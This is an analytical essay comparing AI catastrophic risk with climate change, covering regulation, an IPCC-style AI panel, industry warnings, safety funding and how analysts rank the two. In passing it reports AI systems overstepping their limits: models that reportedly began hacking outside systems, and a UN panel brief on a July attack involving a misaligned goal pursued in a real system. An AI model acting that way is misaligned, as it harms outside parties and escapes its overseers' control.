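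In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggests three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders can obtain these only if the company gives them access. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it also means that the race between developers makes an agreement to end it harder to verify. By contrast, no country can stop others from measuring the carbon dioxide in the air.

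### Prices, limits and safer substitutes

A government can put a price on a harmful activity or limit the amount. Weitzman compared the two in 1974, long before he wrote about climate catastrophes. Suppose a regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs companies to hold back. Let c be how steeply that cost rises with each further unit of restraint, and b how steeply the harm from an extra unit rises as the activity grows. In Weitzman's model, the advantage of a price over a limit is proportional to

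c − b

For carbon dioxide, b is small in any one year because the last tonne emitted does about as much damage as the first. A carbon price therefore works well, because if cuts cost more than expected, companies emit somewhat more and the extra harm is modest. Tipping points are a reason to limit total emissions as well as price them.

The harm from AI might jump at a level of capability that nobody can identify in advance. That makes b very large and favours a limit over a tax, since a company that valued the lead more than the regulator had guessed would pay the tax and continue. The right tax is also unknown. If a new model added 0.1 percentage points to the risk that everyone in the United States dies, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $3.4 trillion, which is more than Anthropic hopes to be worth and would amount to a ban. If the added risk were a tenth of that, the tax would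 be $340 billion, which a rich company might pay.

Another way to make companies pay is to hold them liable after the harm is done. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do far more to make AI companies answer for the harm they cause. Liability would help with fraud, faulty products and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it can do little about extinction because no court would be left to award damages.

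Climate policy also has substitutes for the harmful product. In the world of 100 states, each state gets back 0.3 from its own emissions cuts, so it would make them out of self-interest if their cost fell from 10 to 0.2. Solar and wind power have moved many countries in that direction. Specialized AI, such as software that reads medical scans, offers some of the benefits of AI with little risk of a loss of control. But companies are racing to build general systems because those can do nearly everything. A true substitute would be an equally capable system that people could be sure of controlling, and nobody yet knows how to verify that a system can be controlled. Smaller models are not always safer either. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and alter until few guardrails remain.

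### Agreements and laws in late 2026

Nearly every state has joined the Paris Agreement, though the United States has left. Each party chooses its own target and reports its emissions under common rules, but faces no fine for missing the target. Emissions are still close to their record high, but outsiders can check each party's reports against its target. Many governments have also passed binding laws of their own, including carbon prices and, in Australia, a requirement that listed companies report climate risks.

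The closest American equivalent for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start. No Chinese company signed. In the race example, a single company outside the agreement can undo most of its value.

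Two months later, on 30 November, the companies asked for more. Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside companies, and let the government block training or releases. OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen also report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models.

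Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks OpenAI's proposal amounts to having no limits. He is right if companies judge their own safeguards, but a limit that rises when safeguards are good enough can still restrain a company if someone else makes that judgment.

None of these proposals had become US law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call. The White House (2026) proposed a federal AI framework, which had not been enacted when archivists copied the proposal in July. California and the EU have binding laws, but these mostly require companies to assess, report and reduce risks rather than to stop at a given capability. Britain set up its AI Security Institute to test and study advanced models, not to license them. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help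 in a crisis even if neither country slows down.

### A climate panel for AI

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (June 2026), Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, calls for an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC. The panel would be independent of companies and of any single government, and would publish an assessment perhaps every six months. It would also define dangerous capabilities, build shared tests and protect researchers who report problems.

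Part of this already existed. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and which Bengio co-chairs. The panel published its first report five days after Chatonsky's article and will publish the next in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

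An obvious objection to copying the IPCC is that each cycle of its reports takes six or seven years. The UN panel says the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The table shows how much that complexity would grow between one report and the next at those rates.

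| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years | about 1,250 times | about 260,000 times |

A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, and even a yearly report may describe systems that companies have already replaced. The UN panel can partly solve this problem by publishing short briefs, though these get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. On 21 September, roughly two months after the July attack on Hugging Face, it released a brief about the attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that three conditions researchers had warned about (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it) had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of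 control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The IPCC is slow partly because governments help choose its questions, comment on its drafts and approve its summaries. Having approved a summary, a government can't easily dismiss it later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that rich countries opposed giving governments this kind of influence over the AI panel, while developing countries wanted a limited form of it. As a result, the AI panel is faster and can say unwelcome things, but governments can ignore it more easily. Four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, so it isn't fully independent of the industry.

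Getting access to evidence is a harder problem for an AI panel than working quickly. Climate scientists publish their data, so the IPCC can rely on published research. AI companies hold much of the best evidence about AI, and a panel that reads only published research will miss it. The panel points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which use incident reports and independent scrutiny. An accident investigator with a legal right to a company's records would probably do more for AI safety than a better literature review.

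The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on. Weitzman had the same worry about warming. The political scientist Bentley Allan, whom *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* quotes, argues that climate scientists put warming on the political agenda without first resolving the large uncertainties about its size and timing. They presented it as a security problem that might be catastrophic. An AI panel could do the same, but it would lack the agreement that climate scientists have about the cause.

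### Who is warning whom

Climate scientists almost all agree that people are warming the planet, though they still disagree about how fast and how far it will warm. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 recent papers on climate and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. For decades the public doubt came largely from fossil fuel companies. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that, from the late 1970s on, Exxon's own scientists accurately projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

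Experts disagree about the risk from AI, and people in the industry are warning about it. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10–20%, while Hattiangadi and colleagues call the risk minuscule. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk have all backed some form of slowdown. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%.

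Trent (2026) reports both statements in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* and regards such warnings as marketing, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Rules can also protect the company from smaller competitors. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and small ones can't.

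Karpf makes a more careful case. He believes Amodei means what he says, but points out that the proposals all suit Anthropic and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks inside a company would stay independent. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and those paid well by the company's backers may become as compliant as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it.

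There is also good evidence that the warnings are candid. Hinton and Bengio have given similar warnings from outside the companies. OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though they show competitors where it stands. The warnings are also politically damaging, since AI executives are becoming a liability in Washington, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, but this is weaker evidence because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk they can think of.

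Critics often ask why people who fear AI keep building it. In the race example, a company that puts the loss at 1,000 keeps building when it expects its rival to race, and it has good reason to ask the government to restrain both of them. Continuing to build therefore does not prove that a company is insincere. But a company that was already ahead and cared only about profit might ask for the same rules to keep its lead. A company can also be sincere about the risk and still act carelessly. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported conduct is closer to Exxon's than the public warnings would suggest.

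A warning can be true or false whatever the motive behind it, and someone can be both sincere and self-interested. But motive matters when deciding who should write the rules. Anthropic could answer much of Karpf's criticism by supporting a law that gave evaluators public funding, a right to stay that the company could not revoke, and the power to publish findings the company would rather redact.

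## How neglected each risk is

Spending to reduce either risk tends to have diminishing returns. An extra million dollars usually does more good where others have spent little, because funders tend to pay for the most promising projects first.

Spending on the two risks is hard to compare because analysts count different things. Depending on what they count, the world spends either about three times or a thousand times as much on climate change as on preventing an AI catastrophe.

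### Two trillion dollars for the climate

The thousandfold figure uses total climate finance. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) puts this at just over $2 trillion in 2024, with a preliminary estimate of $2.06 trillion for 2025. Of the 2024 total, $1.9 trillion went to cutting emissions, $64 billion went to adaptation (preparing for the warming that happens anyway), and the rest went to projects that did both.

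Most of this money is ordinary investment that gives the spender something in return, such as a car or income from selling electricity. The total includes wind farms, building renovations and electric cars, and households alone spent $332 billion. Since most new renewable power is now cheaper than new fossil power, many of these purchases would happen even if nobody cared about the climate. Somebody gives up at least part of the money only in grants, which came to $134 billion, and public loans on easy terms, which came to $51 billion, for a total of $185 billion.

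Philanthropic funding is smaller still. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cutting emissions in 2024, or about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) gives a figure of $6 billion, apparently for foundations alone. When foundations earmarked climate money for one part of the world, the United States and Europe received more than 70% of it.

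Climate spending still falls short of what Abraham and colleagues think the world needs, which is at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, three times the present level. The shortfall indicates how much work remains, but we can't infer from it how much an additional dollar would achieve.

### Spending on AI safety

Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), now commits that much in a few days or weeks. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

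The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders whose grants total about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder pays another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. PierreChuzeville (2026) uses a stricter definition in *AI safety philanthropic capital* and counts only $0.22 billion for 2025.

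Companies as well as donors fund AI safety work. In one week of July 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported the company's warning that this share doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The figure is also a small sample, since it covers one week at one company.

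Companies' spending on safety could still be large. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing power for research and used 6% of it for safety would be spending $600 million, more than all the donors in the bulletin gave in 2025. Whether that money belongs in the total depends on what it pays for. Much of what companies call safety work also makes a product more reliable, and they would do some of it even if nobody feared a catastrophe, just as people would build some solar farms without worrying about climate change.

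Another way to judge neglect is to compare protective spending with spending on the activity that creates the danger. Abraham and colleagues report that clean energy now attracts about twice as much investment as fossil fuels. In Anthropic's sample week, other AI research used about 16 times as much computing power as safety research. Not all of that other research makes AI more dangerous, but the contrast with energy is large, and it doesn't depend on each field's total funding.

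### About 1,100 people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 the combined total was about 400. The paper lists 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American equivalent, which gives a rough idea of what governments contribute.

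These numbers rest on guesses about each organization, and they include both overcounts and undercounts. The list includes Apart Research twice and counts 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI. But it leaves out many academics who study AI safety without belonging to a safety organization, and one critic expects those omissions to outweigh the double counting. The company entries also look low, with 85 technical staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

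Chatonsky wrote that the world's alignment researchers would "fit in a single conference hall". A large hall could hold them even if the true number were several times the estimate of 600. Clean energy employed about 35 million people in 2023, as Menon and Dooley note, but nearly all of them build, sell or run equipment. The scientists and officials who work on climate policy would be a fairer comparison, and there are far fewer of them.

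### What the next dollar buys

A common way to model diminishing returns is to assume that every doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then achieves as much as going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Mathematically, the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending:

risk removed = R × t × ln(S) + constant

R is the size of the risk, S is current yearly spending and t is tractability. A doubling of spending removes about 0.69 × t of the risk. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

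marginal value = R × t / S

Take the probabilities from the earlier hypothetical example, a 1% chance of extinction from AI and a 0.1% chance from climate change, and set t at 0.1 for both, so that doubling the budget removes about 7% of the risk. With $1.8 billion already going to AI safety, another $10 million lowers the risk by

0.01 × 0.1 × (10 million / 1.8 billion) = 0.0000056

or about one in 180,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is 44,000 expected deaths averted. With $2.06 trillion already going to the climate, the same $10 million lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 2 billion, which is 4 expected deaths averted. AI comes out ahead by a factor of about 11,000. Ten of that comes from the assumed probabilities, which forecasters dispute, and more than a thousand from the difference in spending.

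The AI result is about $225 per death averted, far below the cost for the best health charities. Such a low figure is a reason to doubt the assumptions, and t is the easiest to doubt. The last column of the table shows the result if AI risk is a hundred times less tractable, so that doubling the budget removes only 0.07% of the risk.

| Climate spending counted | Amount per year | AI's advantage, equal tractability | AI's advantage, AI 100 times less tractable |
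|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $2,060 billion | 11,400 | 114 |
| Grants and cheap public loans | $185 billion | 1,030 | 10 |
| Philanthropy, middle of the range | $15 billion | 83 | 0.8 |
| Work on extreme warming alone (invented) | $0.1 billion | 0.6 | 0.006 |

An advantage below 1 means that climate change is the better use of the money. This is true in the bottom row even with equal tractability, although climate change's assumed risk of extinction is a tenth of AI's. The $100 million in that row is hypothetical, but it shows what happens if a donor treats extreme warming as a separate field.

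The right row depends on what the donor would fund. A wind farm reduces the chance of both 3°C and 6°C of warming, so money for emission cuts joins a $2 trillion effort and belongs in the top row. Almost no one studies how 5°C of warming would affect the world's food trade, so money for such a study belongs near the bottom. For a foundation choosing between a climate campaign and an AI policy institute, the philanthropy row is probably the closest match, and on that comparison the choice depends on tractability.

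The calculation also leaves out harm short of extinction. Including it would raise the estimated benefit of climate spending well above four lives saved per $10 million.

There is little evidence about how tractable AI safety is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with. In both cases the accumulated hazard falls by almost half. But the size of the reduction follows from the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research yields results, so the model illustrates high tractability but doesn't show that AI safety is highly tractable.

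### When money arrives faster than people

A risk can quickly stop being neglected. AI safety funding grew from $0.55 billion to $1.8 billion in a single year, which cut the value of an extra dollar by more than two thirds if the risk and its tractability stayed the same. Spending is now 36 to 180 times Ord's figures for 2020, although his definition may have been narrower. An argument for AI safety that relies on how little anyone spent in 2020 is badly out of date. Climate finance grew by only 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2.5% in 2025.

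The logarithmic formula is also unreliable for a very small field. It implies that the first dollar does infinite good, but a new field needs trained people, tools and working organizations before it can use much money. AI safety still has some of this problem. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the organization's staff increasingly look for gaps and recruit people to fill them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. The funder bulletin estimates that about 70 of the organization's staff work on AI safety, so each handles roughly $14 million a year.

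PierreChuzeville's model suggests that the squeeze could get much worse. In its central scenario, yearly funding jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can sell large amounts of stock, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that well. Its capacity catches up with funding in 2033. The scenario relies on private valuations and guesses about what rich people will do. It also projects only $0.41 billion for 2027, well below what donors already planned to give in 2026, though it uses a stricter definition. The direction is still plausible. If money does pile up like this, AI safety will for some years gain little from an extra dollar and a lot from an extra competent researcher or grantmaker.

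### Research on the worst warming

In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) argue that both climate scientists and people who study existential risk neglect catastrophic climate change. Their main evidence is a 2021 study by Florian Jehn and colleagues, who searched IPCC reports for mentions of each level of warming. They found that warming of 3°C and above came up less often than its probability would justify. A 2022 study by the same group found that the reports had focused even more on low temperatures over time.

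This is a surprising gap, because 3°C is only slightly above UNEP's projection for current policies.

Beard and Kemp offer four explanations for why extreme warming is neglected. The Paris Agreement made 1.5°C and 2°C the official goals, and researchers focused on those levels. Hotter worlds are harder to study because they differ more from anything on record. After decades of attacks by the fossil fuel industry, climate scientists learned to avoid claims that might look alarmist. Many people also fear that talking about the worst case causes despair, although Beard and Kemp find mixed evidence on the effects of hopeful and frightening messages. The IPCC's need for consensus makes the neglect worse, since the statements everyone can accept are seldom about extremes.

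Counting mentions is a crude measure, however. A report that discusses how to stay below 1.5°C names that temperature on every other page, whether or not it says anything about the damage there. Studies of the old high-emissions pathway also often refer to it by its technical name, so a search for temperatures could miss some of them. (Kemp also co-wrote the 2021 study, so this is not an independent assessment of it.)

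The argument is stronger when it concerns what such studies examine. Beard and Kemp say researchers rarely look at two hazards striking together, let alone at cascades of crises like those *Climate Endgame* describes. Even many papers on how wheat yields respond to 4°C of warming don't fill that gap. The evidence is also weakest for this part of the climate chain, which makes it a good candidate for the bottom row of the table. Such research would cost very little next to $2 trillion, though it would reduce the risk only if somebody acted on the findings.

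### Attention

Funding for a risk and public attention to it can change independently. Public debate about AI grew enormously in 2026, and in October The Star described it as having "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". In July, Wakefield (2026) wrote in *Frontier Panic* that AI had replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. Her examples include a letter from employees of every major AI laboratory, a papal document on AI and human dignity, and protests at data centres. She dislikes the alarm about both risks, which she thinks starts from real problems and grows into claims to govern in humanity's name.

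Her examples show that AI is getting more attention, but not that people have stopped worrying about the climate. Polls from the years before the attack on Hugging Face suggest that the two concerns can coexist. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In surveys led by Yale University over the same years, roughly two in three Americans were consistently at least somewhat worried about global warming.

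The new attention has brought in fewer donors than one might expect. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that all the big funders of 2026 except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

### Does one worry push out another?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. Elke Weber, a psychologist who helped popularize the idea, drew on a 2004 study of farmers in the Argentine Pampas. As the farmers became more worried about the climate, they became less worried about politics, although the political situation had not improved.

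The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first wave of deaths. Concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and the participants considered it a bigger threat than the virus. In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues compared worry with attention, using Twitter posts and surveys in the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate.

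Attention therefore seems to be limited, while worry either has no limit or had not reached it. A newspaper has one front page, and a person who spends an hour reading about AI agents does not spend it reading about ice sheets. That person may still give the same answers to a survey about global warming.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and false information. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the immediate harms, which remained the greater worry in every case.

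The experiments compared two fears about AI, not AI with climate change, and they measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines. Months of coverage could have a different effect. Crowding out is also more likely in legislatures than among voters, because a legislature that spends a session on AI has less time for a carbon price, while a voter can easily say they are worried about both. Neither the pandemic surveys nor the headline experiments looked at legislatures.

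There is little sign so far that AI safety is drawing donors' money away from other causes. Early indications from ClimateWorks are that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025, while AI safety funding more than doubled at the largest funder. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. But money for philanthropy was growing during this period, and a fall in the stock market could force donors to choose between causes in ways they have not yet had to.

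## How analysts have ranked the two as priorities

People who award grants or set a legislature's agenda have to put one risk ahead of the other, even if the public can worry about both. Some analysts rank climate change first, some rank AI first, and others refuse to rank them. They don't always mean the same thing by "priority". One writer asks which danger is larger, another asks where an extra year of work would do the most good, and a third asks which risk deserves more newspaper coverage.

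### AI first

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has for years put AI at or near the top of its list of pressing problems and climate change well below it. In 2025 it made AGI its main focus. It judges problems by size, neglectedness and tractability, and gives great weight to future generations, an outlook known as longtermism. Longtermist writers often rely on estimates like Toby Ord's, in which the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from climate change. They add that work on climate change already attracts far more money and talent than work on AI risk.

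This ranking holds under fairly unfavourable assumptions. Even with the superforecasters' low figure for AI, AI is 3.8 times as large a risk as climate change if warming is the main cause in only a tenth of the extinctions linked to it. Philanthropists also give about eight times as much to climate work as to AI safety. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 30, so an extra donation would still do more good on AI unless the risk from AI is more than about 30 times harder to reduce. Nobody can rule that out, because there is so little evidence about what AI safety work achieves. The ranking applies only to the next dollar or the next career, and doesn't imply that governments should spend more in total on AI than on climate change.

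Commentators who took up the question in 2026 rely more on experts' alarm and on speed. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) accepts that warming will cost trillions and, by a World Health Organization estimate, kill an extra 250,000 people a year. But the columnist argues that no climatologist gives a one-in-four chance that nobody will be alive in 2040, while the people who build AI do give frightening numbers. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The columnist concludes that the most optimistic figure from AI experts is probably scarier than the worst from climatologists.

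These figures describe different events. Amodei's 25% covers bad outcomes in general, not only extinction. The survey's 5% came from a question that set no date, so it can't support the columnist's claim that the loss might come "very soon". Some computer scientists think the risk is lower than 5% and have called it minuscule. Climatologists rarely estimate the chance of extinction, so the lack of estimates doesn't show that they think it is low.

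Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, makes a narrower argument that holds up better. Hopkins thinks the real difference between the two risks is timing, but that people compare their sizes instead. AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can adapt, and decisions made in the next few years could shape how the world handles everything else, including the climate.

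A closer deadline is a good reason to act on a problem first, but not to do more about it. Someone with rent due on Friday and a larger tax bill due next year pays the rent first and still has to save for the tax. Climate policy also has deadlines now, because carbon dioxide emitted this year will stay in the air whatever happens later. AI's closer deadline therefore gives it priority mainly for measures that would come too late in five years, such as outside testing of new models.

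Hopkins also describes climate change as a failure of will and AI as a failure of knowledge, though AI involves both. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, but companies can choose not to train one. Slowing down takes agreement and political will, much as cutting emissions does.

### Climate change first

Hattiangadi and colleagues reach the opposite ranking by arguing that the risk from AI is close to zero. They see no reason to expect AGI soon, because nobody knows how to build it. AI companies are counting on AI systems to work out how, but Hattiangadi and colleagues doubt that these systems could design machines more intelligent than people if people can't do it themselves.

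On 4 November 2026, the critics published the claim that there is no evidence that AI is "even remotely likely" to find a route to AGI. This was wrong at the time. AI systems had already solved problems in mathematics and computer science that had defeated specialists for decades, so the fact that people didn't know how to do something was no longer good evidence that AI would fail too. AI was also completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. This evidence doesn't prove that AI will find a route to AGI. Mathematicians can check a proof once they have it, whereas a new training method may need months of expensive experiments to test.

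The critics' conclusion that the risk is "minuscule" would not follow even if AGI were a long way off. A catastrophe in 2070 would still count, and doubts about AGI arriving this decade are little evidence against one then. If "minuscule" means one in a million by 2100, the chance of catastrophe given AGI would have to be about one in 800,000 under the 80% chance of AGI by then that superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance would still need that figure to be as low as one in 100,000. Figures this low require confidence that AGI would be safe, which is not justified by uncertainty about how to build it or by the critics' observation that language models have no intentions.

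Hattiangadi and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticize how OpenAI ran its tests. The facts they cite support strict rules for AI companies, which people who fear losing control of AI also want.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and that journalists accept it because they assume the people who build the technology must know best. He thinks the real counter-argument to this fear concerns how the industry frames the debate rather than the probabilities.

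He is right that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of the world. In the 2022 tournament, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters and no more accurate than a simple rule. But his own account suggests that the industry didn't invent the story, since he lists earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, none of whom sold chatbots. Regardless of who is giving the warnings, anyone deciding how much to spend still needs an estimate.

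Other writers put climate change first because it is already killing people. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes friends gathering excitedly round a phone to read about a 10% chance of extinction from AI, shortly after floods in Nepal that some of them may not have heard about. Prideaux writes that people are losing homes, livelihoods and whole ecosystems, yet remain more captivated by an imagined apocalypse.

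The WHO figure allows a rough test of this view. An extra 250,000 deaths a year is one in every 32,000 people alive. A one-in-32,000 annual risk of extinction from AI would mean the same number of expected deaths, and would add up to about 0.23% by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI higher, at 0.38%, while the sceptics in the later project put it lower, at 0.1%. Someone who shares the sceptics' estimate can therefore rank climate change first if they count only present-day lives and harm. The WHO estimate covers just a few causes of death, so the AI risk that would match climate change's death toll is probably higher than 0.23%.

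The environmental writer Bill McKibben (2026), in *A human environmentalism*, calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but he also takes the danger from AI seriously. He thinks anything that realistically threatens billions of deaths should be unconscionable, and he would shut AI down as far as people still can.

### Refusing to rank

Chatonsky, who wants an AI panel modelled on the IPCC, thinks choosing between the risks is a mistake. He would treat climate change as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a "high-stakes prevention bet" against the worst irreversible outcome.

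The world can certainly pay for work on both risks, but it still has to decide how much to spend on each. Chatonsky refuses to rank the dangers, but his description of them suggests where to spend next. He says that a loss of control over AI would be harder to reverse than even severe climate change, might come much sooner and receives far less effort. Anyone who accepts all three claims should put the next dollar into AI unless it would achieve very little there.

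In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein distinguishes a "small" world, where people can calculate risks, from a "large" one, where the most important events may be ones nobody has imagined. He thinks both warming and AI belong to the large world. People are part of the systems they are changing, so they would need to predict their own reactions too. He cites the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who knows which physical laws every air molecule must obey but considers people the greatest uncertainty in climate change.

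Katzenstein's view fits AI better than climate change. Climate scientists have narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity to within a factor of about two, while AI researchers have no equivalent of the physical laws that made this possible. Governments still have to choose under deep uncertainty. If a government spends a thousand times as much on one risk as on the other, it has ranked them in practice. Katzenstein's view is most useful as a reason to prefer measures that help in many possible futures, such as food reserves, which would help after a run of failed harvests or a cyberattack on ports.

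Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, has argued elsewhere that a small number of powerful companies and states produce most catastrophic risks. If so, limiting their power might reduce several dangers at once. Coal companies and AI laboratories both fit the description, but the same remedy may not work for both. Splitting a dominant AI company into five would reduce its political influence, but it might also create five companies racing to develop advanced AI.

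### Why paying to avert one catastrophe changes the case for the next

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it is wrong to compare risks as if each had a fixed value when the catastrophes and the costs of preventing them are large. All these writers compare the risks this way.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and later. Well-being at each date is −1/C (a relative risk aversion of 2), where C is consumption and today's level is 1.

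| Society prevents | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe alone is worthwhile, but preventing both is worse than preventing just one. Society would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe while the other still threatens, and the cost is only 35%. After preventing the first, it would pay only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the second. Society is then safer, so the second catastrophe would do less damage to well-being, and it is poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more.

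Their general rule needs two quantities for each catastrophe. With risk aversion of 2, they are

B = w / (1 − w) and K = τ / (1 − τ)

where w is the share of consumption society would pay to prevent that catastrophe and τ is the share that prevention would cost. Society should choose the set of catastrophes for which

(1 + the sum of all the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

is largest. Benefits add but costs multiply, so each new project has to clear a higher bar than the one before. If society is already preventing the first catastrophe, the second is worth preventing only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

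This can even rule out the top-ranked project. Suppose that preventing one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth a half, while preventing each of two others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. If society can prevent only one, the first is the best choice and scores 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the other two scores 1.41, so a plan that starts with the best single project and works down the list would miss the best combination.

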